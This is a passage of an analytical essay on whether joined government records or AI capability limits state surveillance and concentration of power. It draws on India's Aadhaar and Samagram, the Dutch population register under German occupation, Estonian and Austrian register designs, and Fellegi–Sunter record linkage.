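# Administrative data integration and AI-enabled concentration of state power

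## The claim and how it can be tested

Administrative data are the records that government bodies collect when they administer taxes, benefits, identity documents, courts, elections and other services. Schools record exam results, hospitals record appointments and tax offices record income. ADR UK's *What is administrative data?*, a guide from a British research programme, also includes electoral registers and records of births, deaths and marriages. Officials collect most of these records to run a service, but the records cover nearly the whole population.

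Government agencies mostly keep their records separate. *Dataveillance* (Clarke, 1994), an early essay on surveillance through records, described how each agency gave people its own client or file number, which made it hard to combine data from different systems. Clarke argued that inefficient data handling had long protected people's privacy. A data silo is a set of records that other agencies cannot use for technical, legal or organisational reasons. Data integration means making records from separate bodies usable together. It was still the exception in the United States in 2025, according to *Introduction to Data Sharing and Integration* (Hawn Nelson, Algrant and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for agencies that want to integrate their data.

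According to one view, these silos are now the main obstacle to AI-driven surveillance. Governments can already get AI models good enough to read and match records on a whole population, the argument goes, but they lack the records in usable form. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, comes close to this view when it warns that comprehensive data integration could give states unprecedented control over citizens. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, emphasizes the models instead. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that powerful AI can itself assemble scattered and individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale.

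If silos are the constraint, laws on combining records restrain a government more than limits on its AI models would, but if Amodei is right, silos protect people less with each new generation of models.

### From a record to an action

Clarke's term for surveillance through records is dataveillance. In personal dataveillance, officials already have a particular person in mind. In mass dataveillance, they monitor a large group in order to find people of interest, or to deter everyone else from misbehaving. Both need the same five steps. Take a court that wants to collect a fine from a man who has moved house:

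1. Collect. The man's employer reports his wages to the tax office, along with his new address.
2. Identify. The court and the tax office each need some way to pick him out from other people with his name. They may use an identifier, which is a number or biometric template that marks records in different databases as belonging to one person, or they may have only a name and a date of birth.
3. Link. A clerk or a program decides that the court's file and the tax file describe the same man. This is record linkage.
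4. Analyse. Someone reads the two files together and concludes that the tax address is the current one.
5. Act. A bailiff goes to the address.

A clerk could do the analysis in this case in a minute. The hard parts are getting the address from the tax office and finding an available bailiff, and a better AI model helps with neither. But suppose the government wants to find everyone whose spending does not fit their declared income, or everyone likely to join a protest. The fourth step then requires a judgment on each of several million people, and is quite plausibly the bottleneck. The main limit on surveillance may therefore depend on the task, even within one country.

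Clarke worried mainly that dataveillance was cheap and getting cheaper, whereas the expense of physical surveillance had kept it to a limited number of people in most countries. This cost difference holds for the first four steps in the chain but much less for the fifth, which still requires someone to act in person.

### Forms of integration

A single giant database is only one way to integrate records. In the simplest design, agencies copy their records into a central store. The National Archives of Australia calls this data consolidation. An investigator who wants a person's address can search the store without asking the tax office.

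With a hub, the records stay where they are and a shared gateway passes queries to many databases. MicroSave's *Leveraging data sharing systems to improve public service delivery in LMICs* (2025) includes Brazil's Conecta.gov.br among its case studies from low- and middle-income countries. Conecta uses gateways to let government bodies exchange data in this way. Through a hub, an investigator can send one request and get back a person's address from tax records, their benefit claims and any other records the hub can reach. The tax office can still refuse a query if the hub's rules allow it.

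Pairwise exchange is narrower because each agreement covers only two agencies, one of which answers the other's requests. A court that has an agreement with the tax office, for example, can get addresses from it but nothing from the hospitals. Connecting every pair among ten agencies would take 45 such agreements, while a hub would require only ten connections.

Some systems mix these designs. GovInsider's *Estonia’s X-Road* describes a system in which agencies exchange data over a common layer, but each ministry manages access to its own database and the data is not pooled. Engineers tend to compare such designs on reliability. For example, GovStack's *Architecture Patterns*, a specification for government software, warns that a central gateway standardises access but concentrates risk.

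To assess surveillance, we can look at how much an official can learn from one request and who can stop it. A hub that answers every query from the interior ministry gives that ministry roughly the same access as a central store would. Clarke (1992) made much the same point in *The Resistible Rise*, arguing that a proposed US National Data Center was beyond the technology of the 1960s, but that by the 1990s Australia could have built a distributed version.

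### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that AI surveillance "depends on" joined data could mean that surveillance requires joined data, that joined data is enough to make it possible, or that a lack of joined data is the main thing limiting it. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems under different political regimes, cites the political scientist James Scott for the claim that states have sought to centralise information as a precondition for administrative control. This is the weakest of the three claims. An outcome cannot occur without its precondition, but more of the precondition does not necessarily produce more of the outcome. Computerised surveillance requires electricity, for example, yet in most capitals more electricity would not produce more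 surveillance.

The claim that integration is sufficient means that control follows once the records are joined. Few people say this outright. *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) comes close when it argues that if China's social credit system fully integrated its functions and connected to other data programmes, it would eventually produce a state that comprehensively monitors and controls its subjects. Read strictly, this argument takes for granted the officials who must act on the data.

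The binding constraint is the input whose increase would currently raise the outcome most. The idea comes from *Growth Diagnostics*, a development economics paper by Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005). Poor economies suffer from many distortions at once, and no government can fix them all. The paper therefore advises governments to start with the distortion that has the largest multiplier, λ*ⱼ*, which is the direct gain in welfare from easing distortion *j* slightly.

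Two of their warnings also apply here. The first is that the largest distortion need not be the binding one. A very high tax on foreign borrowing hardly matters in an economy that has enough savings but too little demand for investment. Similarly, a country's records can be badly scattered while the binding limit on state control is its police. The second warning is that easing one distortion can make another worse. A government that joins error-ridden records may give its officers so many false matches that it ends up with less control than before.

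### Minimum and substitution

A toy model makes the difference between the claims easier to see. Let D stand for joined data, M for model capability (how well an AI system reads, matches, infers, writes software and acts) and E for enforcement capacity, meaning the officials, police, courts and force available to act on what the system reports. Put each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let control be

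C = min(D, M, E)

with D = 0.3, M = 0.9 and E = 0.6. Suppose a government wants to find 1,000 people this year. Its joined records cover 300 of them, its software could analyse 900 files and its officers could make 600 visits. It finds 300 people. Better models change nothing. Doubling D to 0.6 doubles control to 0.6, and beyond that point more data is useless as well, because the officers can make no more visits.

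All three inputs are preconditions in this model, since control is zero if any of them is zero, but none is sufficient on its own. D is the only input that limits control, and only while it is below 0.6.

Growth economists use a softer version of the same idea. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output as

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task *i*, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is below 1 the tasks are complements, or "weak links": even with infinite output of every other task, the total is only as large as the output of the scarcest one. As σ falls towards zero, the formula approaches the plain minimum. When σ is above 1 the tasks are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of another.

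The minimum can be compared with two other simple rules. If D, M and E are success rates, so that each step loses a share of the people who reach it, control is their product. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, control is something like their average.

| How the inputs combine | Control at the start | M rises by 0.1 | D rises by 0.1 | D doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
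| Product | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Data is the binding constraint whether control depends on the minimum or the product of the inputs, but better models are worthless only under the minimum. So someone can accept that data is the binding constraint and still expect better models to matter. The average cannot be right as it stands, because it implies that a government with no officers would still have some control. It is more plausible that only data and models can substitute for each other, since a strong model might infer an address from a few scraps of data where a weak one would need the tax record.

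Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because an attacker who breaks one link can do great damage. Mass surveillance does not fit that pattern very well because it needs a working chain, so a weak link would delay it just as it delays growth.

### When AI does the integrating

So far D and M have been independent, which is probably the model's most doubtful assumption. Joining databases is skilled work. Someone has to match columns that hold the same information, such as "residence" in one table and "home address" in another (schema matching), then link the records and resolve conflicts between sources. If AI can do this, D rises with M.

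In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, Steiner and Bizer (2026) tested automatic data integration on video games, companies and music, with three datasets to merge in each field. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the columns, standardised values, labelled example pairs to train the linking software and produced reference answers for resolving conflicts. It found all 67 column correspondences, as did the graduate students it was compared with. Setting up each merge took GPT-5.2 about two hours and cost about $9, while the human work took at least 19 hours. The merged datasets were similar in size and completeness to those the students produced.

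The tables were flat and public, however, and may have been in the model's training data. The model also did worse on values that change over time. For the company data, the rules it chose for settling conflicts were right 74% of the time, compared with 86% when people supplied the reference answers. The gap arose largely because the model gave current revenues and headquarters where the sources held older ones. Home addresses also change, and a model cannot supply a private citizen's address from its training data as it can the location of Apple's headquarters.

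Results on messier data are less encouraging. *Towards Trustworthy and Cost-Efficient Data Integration* (2026) reports that language models often lose accuracy and become expensive at the scale of a large organisation. *RUBICON* (2026) reports that users who had tried AI agents on their own scattered sources got helpful answers to simple research questions but could not reproduce them reliably. Better models might well reduce these problems.

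D is the smaller of T, the share of records that the technology can join, and P, the share that agencies let one another use, so D = min(T, P). Better models can raise T, but they do not by themselves raise P. If T is 0.3 and P is 0.8, better models raise D, and control rises with no change in the law, but if P is also 0.3, D stays at 0.3. Technical obstacles and obstacles to permission are both common. MicroSave lists poor infrastructure and low digitisation alongside fragmented governance, and Hawn Nelson and colleagues describe government lawyers and privacy officers who limit data sharing to avoid risk.

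Amodei's example concerns records of people's movements, web browsing and associations that the US government can buy without a warrant. P is already high in this case. The example supports the view that AI joins scattered data once a government has access to it, but it doesn't show what happens when a tax office refuses to share its data.

### Three tests

Nobody can read D, M and E off a real government, but some combinations of them would tell the views apart.

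If data is the binding constraint on a state's control over its citizens, a state with strong models and scattered data should have little control, however good its models are. Its control should be high if models can substitute for data or do the integrating themselves. A state with joined data and weak models provides a second test. If data was the constraint, control should have risen when the state joined its records, even with ordinary database software. If control barely rose, integration was not sufficient, and either models or enforcement was the constraint.

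The most informative comparison is one in which models improve while data stays fixed. Control should stay the same if it is limited by the scarcest input and that input is data, but it should rise if better models can substitute for data. Keeping data fixed is difficult because AI may itself integrate agencies' records. One sign of this is that records become joined soon after better models arrive, with no new law or agreement.

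Changes in enforcement can confound any of these comparisons, because a government that joins its records may also hire police and buy software in the same year. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) attributes the danger to the combination of advanced technology, computing power, abundant data, data brokers and a risky political environment. If that is right, cases in which only one of these factors changed will be rare.

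The choice of definition can also determine a study's result. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined whether researchers' work and computing power substitute for each other in AI research. When computing power was defined as total research computing, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When it was defined as experiments near the scale of the largest models, the estimate was about −0.10, effectively zero, which makes them complements. "Data" is at least as hard to define. A government may hold records on everybody but be able to search only a fraction of them together, so whether a study finds data plentiful or scarce will depend on whether it counts all the records held or only the usable ones.

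Even a sound estimate of substitution describes only the present. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, part of a debate about AI and economic growth, argues that a current overall rate of substitution cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. Models might make up for missing records today but later require a record that nothing can replace.

### Control over citizens and control within the state

In the toy model, C is control over citizens. Power concentration means a shift of effective control towards a few people, and it can also happen inside the state, when a leadership gains control at the expense of courts, ministries or the legislature. The scholars whose work Sania and colleagues review treat repressing citizens and appeasing ruling elites as separate tasks for an authoritarian government.

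Integration can increase the state's power over citizens without concentrating power within the state, or do the reverse. If every police officer could see every record, the state would gain power over citizens, but that power would be spread among thousands of officers. If only the president's office had this access, most people might notice nothing, but the office could look for compromising tax or health records on judges, legislators and its own ministers. Access to the records may be nearly all the office lacks, because pressuring perhaps a few hundred people takes little enforcement capacity, and a handful of aides could read the files with little help from AI.

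Silos also matter because a tax agency that holds its own records can refuse to share them. A leader who wants those records must persuade, replace or overrule somebody, and a central store removes that person from the process. But separate systems can still be unsafe. Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems under executive direction often escape formal oversight, while fragmented ones spread responsibility so thinly that nobody answers for them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI as automatically safe, and makes the outcome depend on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. Judging power within the state therefore requires knowing who can run a query and who can refuse it, which cannot be learned from the number of joined records.

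## Identity numbers and population registers

A national identity number is a number that a government gives to each resident, and a population register is a list of everyone who lives in a country, usually with their current address. Governments introduced both for ordinary administration such as taxes, pensions and elections. Officials can use them to identify a person and link that person's files with simple software, or even with paper cards. Identity numbers and registers are therefore a good test of whether linked records are dangerous without AI, and of whether linking records is enough to give a state control.

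### How a number joins databases

India's Aadhaar is the largest biometric identity system in the world. At an enrolment centre, an operator records a resident's ten fingerprints, both irises, a photograph and details such as name and address. The centre encrypts the data and sends it to a central repository, according to Biometric Update's *Indian government conducts ongoing analysis of biometric identity database*. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the system, then compares the new biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, the resident gets a 12-digit number for life.

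Removing duplicates in this way is much harder than checking one person's fingerprint, since each enrolment requires a search of the whole database. UIDAI (2012) analysed 84 million enrolments and estimated that its software missed 0.035% of duplicates. The software raised false alarms for 0.057% of applicants, according to Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal*, so staff had to review about 570 cases by hand for every million enrolments. But false alarms rise roughly in proportion to the number of people on file. With the 1.45 billion numbers India had generated by 2026, the same software would wrongly flag nearly 10,000 applicants in every million. A register of this size therefore needs good matching software. In February 2026 UIDAI was rolling out a new AI-based platform, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI rolls out home-grown biometric deduplication platform, ID document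 verification*.

Some duplicates got through anyway. In *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, India's national auditor, the CAG, blamed poor-quality biometrics and missing document checks. UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, Firstpost reported, or less than 0.1% of the total.

To authenticate a customer, a ration shop or bank sends the person's number and fingerprint to UIDAI, which compares the print with that one person's record and replies yes or no. Some agencies also get the person's name, date of birth, gender, address and photograph. UIDAI (2018) stated that it does not collect the purpose, location or details of these transactions. If so, a police officer with access to the central database could find out where someone lives but little else about their life.

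The number starts to link records when other agencies add it to their own databases, a step Indian officials call seeding. Vikaspedia's *Aadhaar seeding in bank accounts using CSC* explains that a bank that seeds its accounts keeps its own customer numbers and puts the Aadhaar number next to them. If a ration office and a pension office both seed their records, a clerk comparing their lists no longer has to decide whether S. Kumar and Suresh Kumar are the same man, because a one-line query matches rows that have the same 12 digits.

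The work of seeding databases with an identity number grows with the number of databases, but the number of possible joins grows roughly with its square. Thirty databases need thirty rounds of seeding, after which anyone with access to all of them can join any of 435 pairs. Joins miss people when seeding is incomplete. If the ration office has seeded 90% of its records and the pension office 80%, and the gaps are unrelated, a join will find only 72% of the people on both lists. A critic quoted by the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, warned that once gas suppliers, banks, ration offices and hospitals all hold the number, the state can "see" a citizen at will.

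### The Dutch register under German occupation

Officials used numbers to control people long before there were computers. On the San Carlos reservation in Arizona in 1884, the US authorities gave each Native American man a numbered brass tag, entered his name in a book and severely punished anyone who failed to wear the tag. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which officials misused population data or tried to. Six of them are from the Holocaust, and the Dutch case is probably the best known.

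The Netherlands completed a comprehensive population register before Germany invaded in May 1940. H. W. Methorst, who directed the national statistics bureau, had written in 1938 that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify local administration and help social research.

In January 1941 the German administration in the Netherlands ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that some 160,820 people registered and that the Nazis classed 140,001 of them as Jewish. Clerks copied the information onto the cards in the population register, and a central inspectorate typed two card catalogues of Jews, one of them for the German office that chose whom to deport. The work took months, even with 25 extra typists. The German security police did not want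 to wait, so they told the municipalities to send lists of their Jewish inhabitants.

Deportations to the death camps began in July 1942. The Holocaust killed 73% of Jews in the Netherlands, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Seltzer and Anderson argue that the register and the identity cards based on it played an important role. Their most specific evidence is that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, even though the refugees had fewer roots in the country. They think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration.

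Croes disagrees that the near-complete register explains the low survival rate of Jews in the Netherlands. He and Peter Tammes compared the municipal lists with a memorial book of the dead to calculate survival rates in 306 municipalities, covering 126,619 people. The rate was 20% in the province of Drenthe and 51% in Utrecht. Registration cannot explain this difference, because all municipalities had registered Jews in the same way. Croes concluded that registration could at best make persecution easier. He also found that, in the country as a whole, German Jews, the largest group of refugees, survived no more often than Dutch Jews, while Jews of other nationalities survived more often.

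This last finding weakens Seltzer and Anderson's argument less than it seems to, because Croes and Tammes drew their sample from the registration lists. Anyone who had avoided registration was not in it. (Croes does report that hardly anyone is known to have refused.)

His main argument also has a gap, because a factor that is the same throughout a country can help explain why that country differs from another, even though it cannot explain differences within the country. If the register lowered survival by 20 percentage points in every Dutch town, survival would still vary between towns for other reasons, but the Dutch average would be 20 points lower than without the register.

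Croes's preferred explanation is the fierce hunt for Jews in hiding in some parts of the country. His own figures allow a rough check:

| | Netherlands | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 |
| Survived | 27% | 60% |
| Went into hiding | at least 28,000 | about 30,000 |
| Caught in hiding | at least 12,000 | at most 8,240 |

If Jews in the Netherlands had survived at the Belgian rate, about 46,000 more would have lived. The number of people arrested in hiding differs between the two countries by about 4,000, or perhaps twice that, since Croes thinks the Dutch figure could be several thousand too low. Most of the gap must therefore come from people who never went into hiding, for whom an address mattered most. From September 1942, about half of those ordered to report for transport did not turn up, and the Germans had to fetch them from their homes.

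Other factors could also have kept Dutch Jews from hiding. Historians whom Croes reviews point to a more fanatical occupation government, a lack of forests, and the late start of the Dutch resistance. Only 35% of Jews in Antwerp survived, although Belgium's population registration was less thorough. The register probably raised the Dutch death rate, but nobody has shown by how much.

Croes's evidence is better on enforcement, because policing varied between districts that all used the same register. Fewer Jews survived where more of the local policemen were pro-German. In Utrecht, loosely supervised detectives let many people go, sometimes for money. In Amsterdam, 54 Dutch Nazis working for bounties caught about 8,370 people. However, survival was lower in districts where the security police hunted moderately hard than in those where they hunted hardest. Croes suspects that the police made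 the most effort where ordinary deportation had failed.

Identifying Jewish residents took almost no analysis, because officials had marked their cards with a J.

### Aadhaar's scale and the state databases

India had generated 1.45 billion Aadhaar numbers by May 2026, according to UIDAI's *Enrolment Dashboard* (2026). The IT ministry said about 1.34 billion of the holders were live in March (Asianet Newsable, *India's Aadhaar system serves 134 crore users, logs 17,000 cr txns*, 2026). Agencies made 2.2 billion authentications in October 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025), an average of between one and two per holder. AI has also made authentication easier by letting people use a face scan, as did nearly 60% of the pensioners who proved online in November 2025 that they were still alive.

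State governments went beyond authentication, which does not by itself combine a person's records, and built State Resident Data Hubs, databases of everyone living in a state. Delhi's hub was to hold each resident's name, gender, age, photograph and address and serve as the "single source of truth" for other departments, according to Delhi eGovernance Society's *State Resident Data Hub (SRDH) of Aadhar*. The Tamil Nadu IT department's *State Resident Data Hub (SRDH)* describes a plan for a unified, Aadhaar-enabled database of all citizens, open to every department that delivers services.

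The central government did not know how far the states had gone in joining residents' records. In March 2018 a member of parliament asked how many State Resident Data Hubs were active, and whether they held full profiles of residents, including caste and religion. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology replied in *State Resident Data Hubs* (2018) that it was still collecting the information. The central government issued the number that made it possible to join the records, but the states did the joining, and a national regulator could not easily see it.

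### What the Supreme Court allowed

In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. According to Drishti IAS's summary, *Supreme Court Upholds Aadhaar's Constitutional Validity*, the majority held that neither the law nor the system's architecture tends to create a surveillance state. The government could still require Aadhaar numbers for welfare benefits and income tax returns.

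But the court struck down section 57 of the Act, which had let companies demand Aadhaar in exchange for goods or services, and ended the compulsory links to mobile phones, bank accounts and school admissions, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' association. IndiaSpend's *Host of private companies, organisations shut out of Aadhaar* reported that the court also required officials to get approval from a judicial officer, such as a sitting High Court judge, before obtaining Aadhaar information on national security grounds.

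These limits restrain companies more than the state. The two links the court left in place were to tax and welfare records, which show what people earn and what support they depend on.

The ruling also covered only Aadhaar, not the joining of records in general. Barely three weeks later, the southern state of Telangana offered the central government a system called Samagram, which joins about 30 databases by name and address, without any unique number. In the email making the offer, which HuffPost India obtained for *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020), a senior official cited the judgment as the reason to look for a system that did not depend on Aadhaar. The outlet's reporter watched another official type in the names of a local sports star and the star's father. Twelve records came up in seconds, including exam results, a passport and four vehicles.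 The software had also identified a sibling whom the star had never declared to the government.

Senior police officers can use Samagram to map a person's family and contacts. The official in charge of electronic services argued that the Aadhaar ruling did not cover the system, and that consent was unnecessary because the departments already held the data. Telangana claimed the system was about 96% accurate. If that means about 96% of people have a correct profile, about 1.2 million of the state's 30 million residents have an incorrect one.

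### Extensions up to 2026

Companies regained some of their access in 2019, when Parliament amended the law to let banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar from customers who volunteered it. The government opened authentication to more private firms in 2025. According to the Marathi-language outlet Pudhari News, by late 2026 UIDAI was also promoting offline checks through its app for hotels, hospitals and gig workers.

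The more important extension for surveillance used the National Population Register rather than Aadhaar. By December 2025 the government had connected the register to NATGRID, a platform that lets police and investigators query government and private databases. The register holds details of about 1.19 billion residents, family by family, according to Vision IAS's *Govt links intel grid to National Population Register* (2025). NATGRID's analysis tool, Gandiva, recognises faces and works out which records belong to the same person. With the register it can also trace who is related to whom. Organiser's *NATGRID* (2026) adds that Gandiva can show connections that no investigator has asked about.

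India created this register under its citizenship law, as a minister explained in Rajya Sabha (2014), the record of parliament's upper house. The 2018 safeguards for Aadhaar data may therefore not apply to it.

NATGRID handles about 45,000 requests a month, or roughly one a year for every 2,200 people in the register. That rate looks more like investigators checking suspects than a search of the whole population. Access rules, the number of investigators or the number of cases may limit the volume. Data probably does not, since the system could presumably answer many more requests. If Gandiva starts to produce its own leads, the load will shift to the officers who have to follow them up.

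With welfare, by contrast, the state can act without sending anyone. According to Choubey's *Voter ID cards, not Aadhaar, to access Panchayati Raj benefits now* (2026), a minister announced on 30 October 2026 that biometrics and a voter ID number would replace Aadhaar for claiming benefits under a new village development scheme. He later said that the voter ID would be added to Aadhaar, and no formal order had followed by mid-November. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) objected that a recent revision had removed about 130 million names from the voter rolls, many of them belonging to Muslims, women and poor people. Under the minister's plan, people wrongly removed from the rolls could lose their pensions as well as their votes.

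Officials can stop a person's payment in one system by changing a record in another, without sending a bailiff or policeman. Enforcement capacity hardly limits this kind of control, and a government could need little more than a link between two databases. People would also find it hard to tell a deliberate removal from a mistake.

Some recent changes have loosened requirements to use Aadhaar. An official notification in October 2026 let people without Aadhaar use other documents to claim certain benefits, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026) reports that in November Delhi made Aadhaar authentication voluntary on its Unified Citizen Data Platform and accepted voter IDs and driving licences instead. Accepting other documents helps people whose fingerprints fail to scan, but it does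 little to keep their records separate, since a voter ID number can also be used to link databases.

### Designs that limit joining

Estonia links its records at least as thoroughly as India but puts more controls on the links. Every resident has one personal code, which appears in nearly all government databases. Ministries exchange data through X-Road. Each ministry controls access to its own database, and servers at both ends sign, timestamp and log each message. For many of their records, residents can also check on a state portal which agencies have viewed them, so a police officer who looks up an ex-partner leaves a trace that the ex-partner can find.

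However, a log does not stop a query, and these controls work better against a nosy official than against a government. If a new law gave the interior ministry the right to query every database, its software could copy a record on each of Estonia's roughly 1.4 million residents in about four hours, at 100 queries a second. People would see the queries in their logs unless the law also closed the portal.

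The Nordic countries rely even more on law. Sweden introduced personal numbers in 1947 and Denmark in 1968, and the numbers now appear in tax, health, school and employment records. Statisticians join these records so routinely that Denmark took its 1981 census entirely from registers. The main safeguard is a rule that the statistics office may receive data on individuals but may not pass them to the police or the tax authority. Nothing in the number itself enforces this rule, so two agencies that exchanged files could join them the same day.

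Austria has built a limit into the numbers. Each person has a secret source number, and each sector of government, such as tax or health, uses a different code derived from it:

code = H(source number, sector)

H is a one-way function, meaning a computer can easily calculate the code from the source number but cannot feasibly work backwards. A woman might be 7Qx4 to the tax office and mP92 to a hospital. Someone who stole both databases could not tell from the codes that the two records are hers. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that only the Source-PIN Authority can generate the codes without the person's card, and that data protection law limits when it may do so.

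That authority is also the weak point. It could calculate both codes for all of Austria's roughly nine million residents and put them in one table, which would undo the separation between the two sectors. A parliament could order it to do this. The records also still contain names and dates of birth, which are often enough to match them without an identifier.

India adopted a similar idea in 2018, when UIDAI began giving many agencies a token that differs from one agency to the next, to "reduce the ability to merge databases" (OpenGov Asia, 2018). But agencies that UIDAI classed as "global" still received the Aadhaar number. Many databases also already contained the number by then, and removing a common number from every copy of a database is much harder than keeping it out from the start.

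A government with a secure majority could reverse any of these designs. The designs differ in how many people would have to cooperate and in whether anyone outside would notice. Each Estonian ministry would have to open its databases, or be ordered to, whereas in Austria the cooperation of one authority would be enough.

Officials do not always refuse to help misuse data, either. Seltzer and Anderson found that Nazi initiative alone could explain the misuse in only two of their six Holocaust cases, Germany and Poland. The heads of the statistical agencies in France and Norway themselves proposed large new data collections during the war. In the Netherlands, J. L. Lentz, a Dutch official, adapted the general register to create special ones for Jews and Gypsies.

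### Necessity and sufficiency

The Dutch case shows that a government can use joined records against people without AI. In the toy model, control is zero when AI capability is zero, so the model fits this case only if clerks can supply the analysis. Clerks can do so when the register already marks the people the government is looking for. A government looking for likely protesters has no such mark to use, and none of these registers shows how well it could find them without AI.

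Integration may not be necessary either. The occupiers in the Netherlands needed only a list of addresses and one fact about each person's descent, far less than the 30 databases in Telangana. Where they lacked that fact, they ordered people to supply it. Keeping databases separate would have offered little protection, because a single register with one sensitive column can be enough to find a whole group.

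Integration is also not sufficient. Dutch towns with the same register had very different Jewish survival rates, and Denmark has had joined records and a capable police force for decades without persecuting anyone using its register. Denmark would score high on data and enforcement in the toy model, so the model must describe what a state could do if its leaders wanted to. What a state actually does also depends on its laws and elections. These offer some protection, but the Netherlands also had a democratic government and a well-run register in 1938, and the occupiers ordered the registration of Jews only eight months after the invasion.

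In countries like these, more integration would add little to what the state can already do. If data is the main limit on state power anywhere, it is more likely to be where agencies have no common identity number or refuse to share their files.

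## Matching records about the same person

Agencies that share no identity number have to match people by details such as name, date of birth and address. Clerks misspell names and addresses, people move or marry, and strangers often share some of these details. In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method for weighing such evidence. It is still the most widely used, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field.

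### The Fellegi–Sunter method

The method uses two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when two records describe the same person. It is less than 1 because of typing errors and out-of-date entries. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe different people. If the field agrees, the pair gets a weight of log₂(*m*/*u*). If it disagrees, the weight is log₂((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)), which is normally negative. The method then adds up the weights for all the fields.

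Suppose a court has a man's name, date of birth and old postcode. It finds a tax record with the same name and date of birth but a different postcode. With invented but plausible probabilities, the weights are:

| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.00004 | +14.6 | −5.1 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.0001 | +13.0 | −2.3 |

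The total is 9.8 + 14.6 − 2.3 = 22.1. Since 2 to the power of 22.1 is about 4.5 million, this pattern is about 4.5 million times as likely if the records describe the same man as if they describe two different men.

The software compares the total with two thresholds. It links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter proved that this rule sends the fewest pairs to the clerk for any chosen rates of false and missed links, as Sadinle explains in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016). But someone must still choose the rates, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice of thresholds subjective.

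Adding up the weights also assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently of one another. Twins violate this assumption. They share a surname, a date of birth and usually an address because they are twins, but the method counts these matches as three separate pieces of evidence that their records belong to one person.

### Why errors grow with scale

Whether odds of 4.4 million to one are conclusive depends on how many records the court searches. In a town register of 100,000 people that includes the man once, the odds that this record is his are about 44 to 1 in favour. In a national register of 300 million, they are about 69 to 1 against, because about 12 strangers will have the same name and date of birth.

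The problem is worse when a government searches for many people at once. Comparing one million people with 300 million records involves 3×10¹⁴ pairs, so even a false-match rate of one in a billion produces 300,000 false links. If all one million people are in the records and the software finds them, 23% of the links will be wrong, but if only 10,000 are, 97% will be wrong. Searches in which few people should have a match, such as US checks of voter rolls for non-citizens, are therefore especially likely to lead to false accusations.

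Comparing every pair would also take too long. Most software therefore uses blocking, comparing only records that already agree on something, such as date of birth. There are about 25,000 plausible dates of birth, so blocking on them leaves about 12,000 records to compare with each person instead of 300 million. But the software then misses any true match with a mistyped date, which is 3% of true matches given the probabilities above. A second round that blocks on name and postcode would reduce the loss to about 0.8% if the errors are independent. Blocking does little to prevent false links, since the man's 12 namesakes share his date of birth and end up in his block.

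Germany plans to base its 2031 census entirely on government registers, many of which may still lack a common number. Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, simulated linking the registers with a synthetic population of 80 million. They used Splink, a program based on the Fellegi–Sunter method, with eight blocking rules, and tested 1,458 combinations of assumptions. On average, more than 99.9% of the links were correct when no record had a common number. But even under optimistic assumptions, the software missed between 500,000 and one million people in each large register, partly because Schnell and Weiand set it to avoid false links, as German statisticians customarily do.

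With only name, sex and date of birth, the software missed an average of 3.8% of true matches at the lowest error level. Adding place of birth cut this to 0.9%. Schnell and Weiand doubt that better AI would solve the problem, because the registers do not contain enough identifying information.

Clerks could resolve some of the unclear cases. Schnell and Weiand estimate that working through 450,000 cases would take about 66 people one year and cost €3.6 million per register. Leaving people out is a serious problem for a census office, and more than 500 municipalities are already suing over the 2022 count. But linking 96% of the population might be enough for an interior ministry.

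Even when a government gives everyone a common number, as India did with Aadhaar, officials first have to match each record in existing databases to the right number by name and date of birth. When Germany tried to add tax numbers to its weapons register, it could assign them to only about 90% of the people listed.

### What language models add

A language model can read two records as text and judge whether they describe the same person. For example, it can recognise the same name written in two alphabets, whereas conventional software mostly compares letters.

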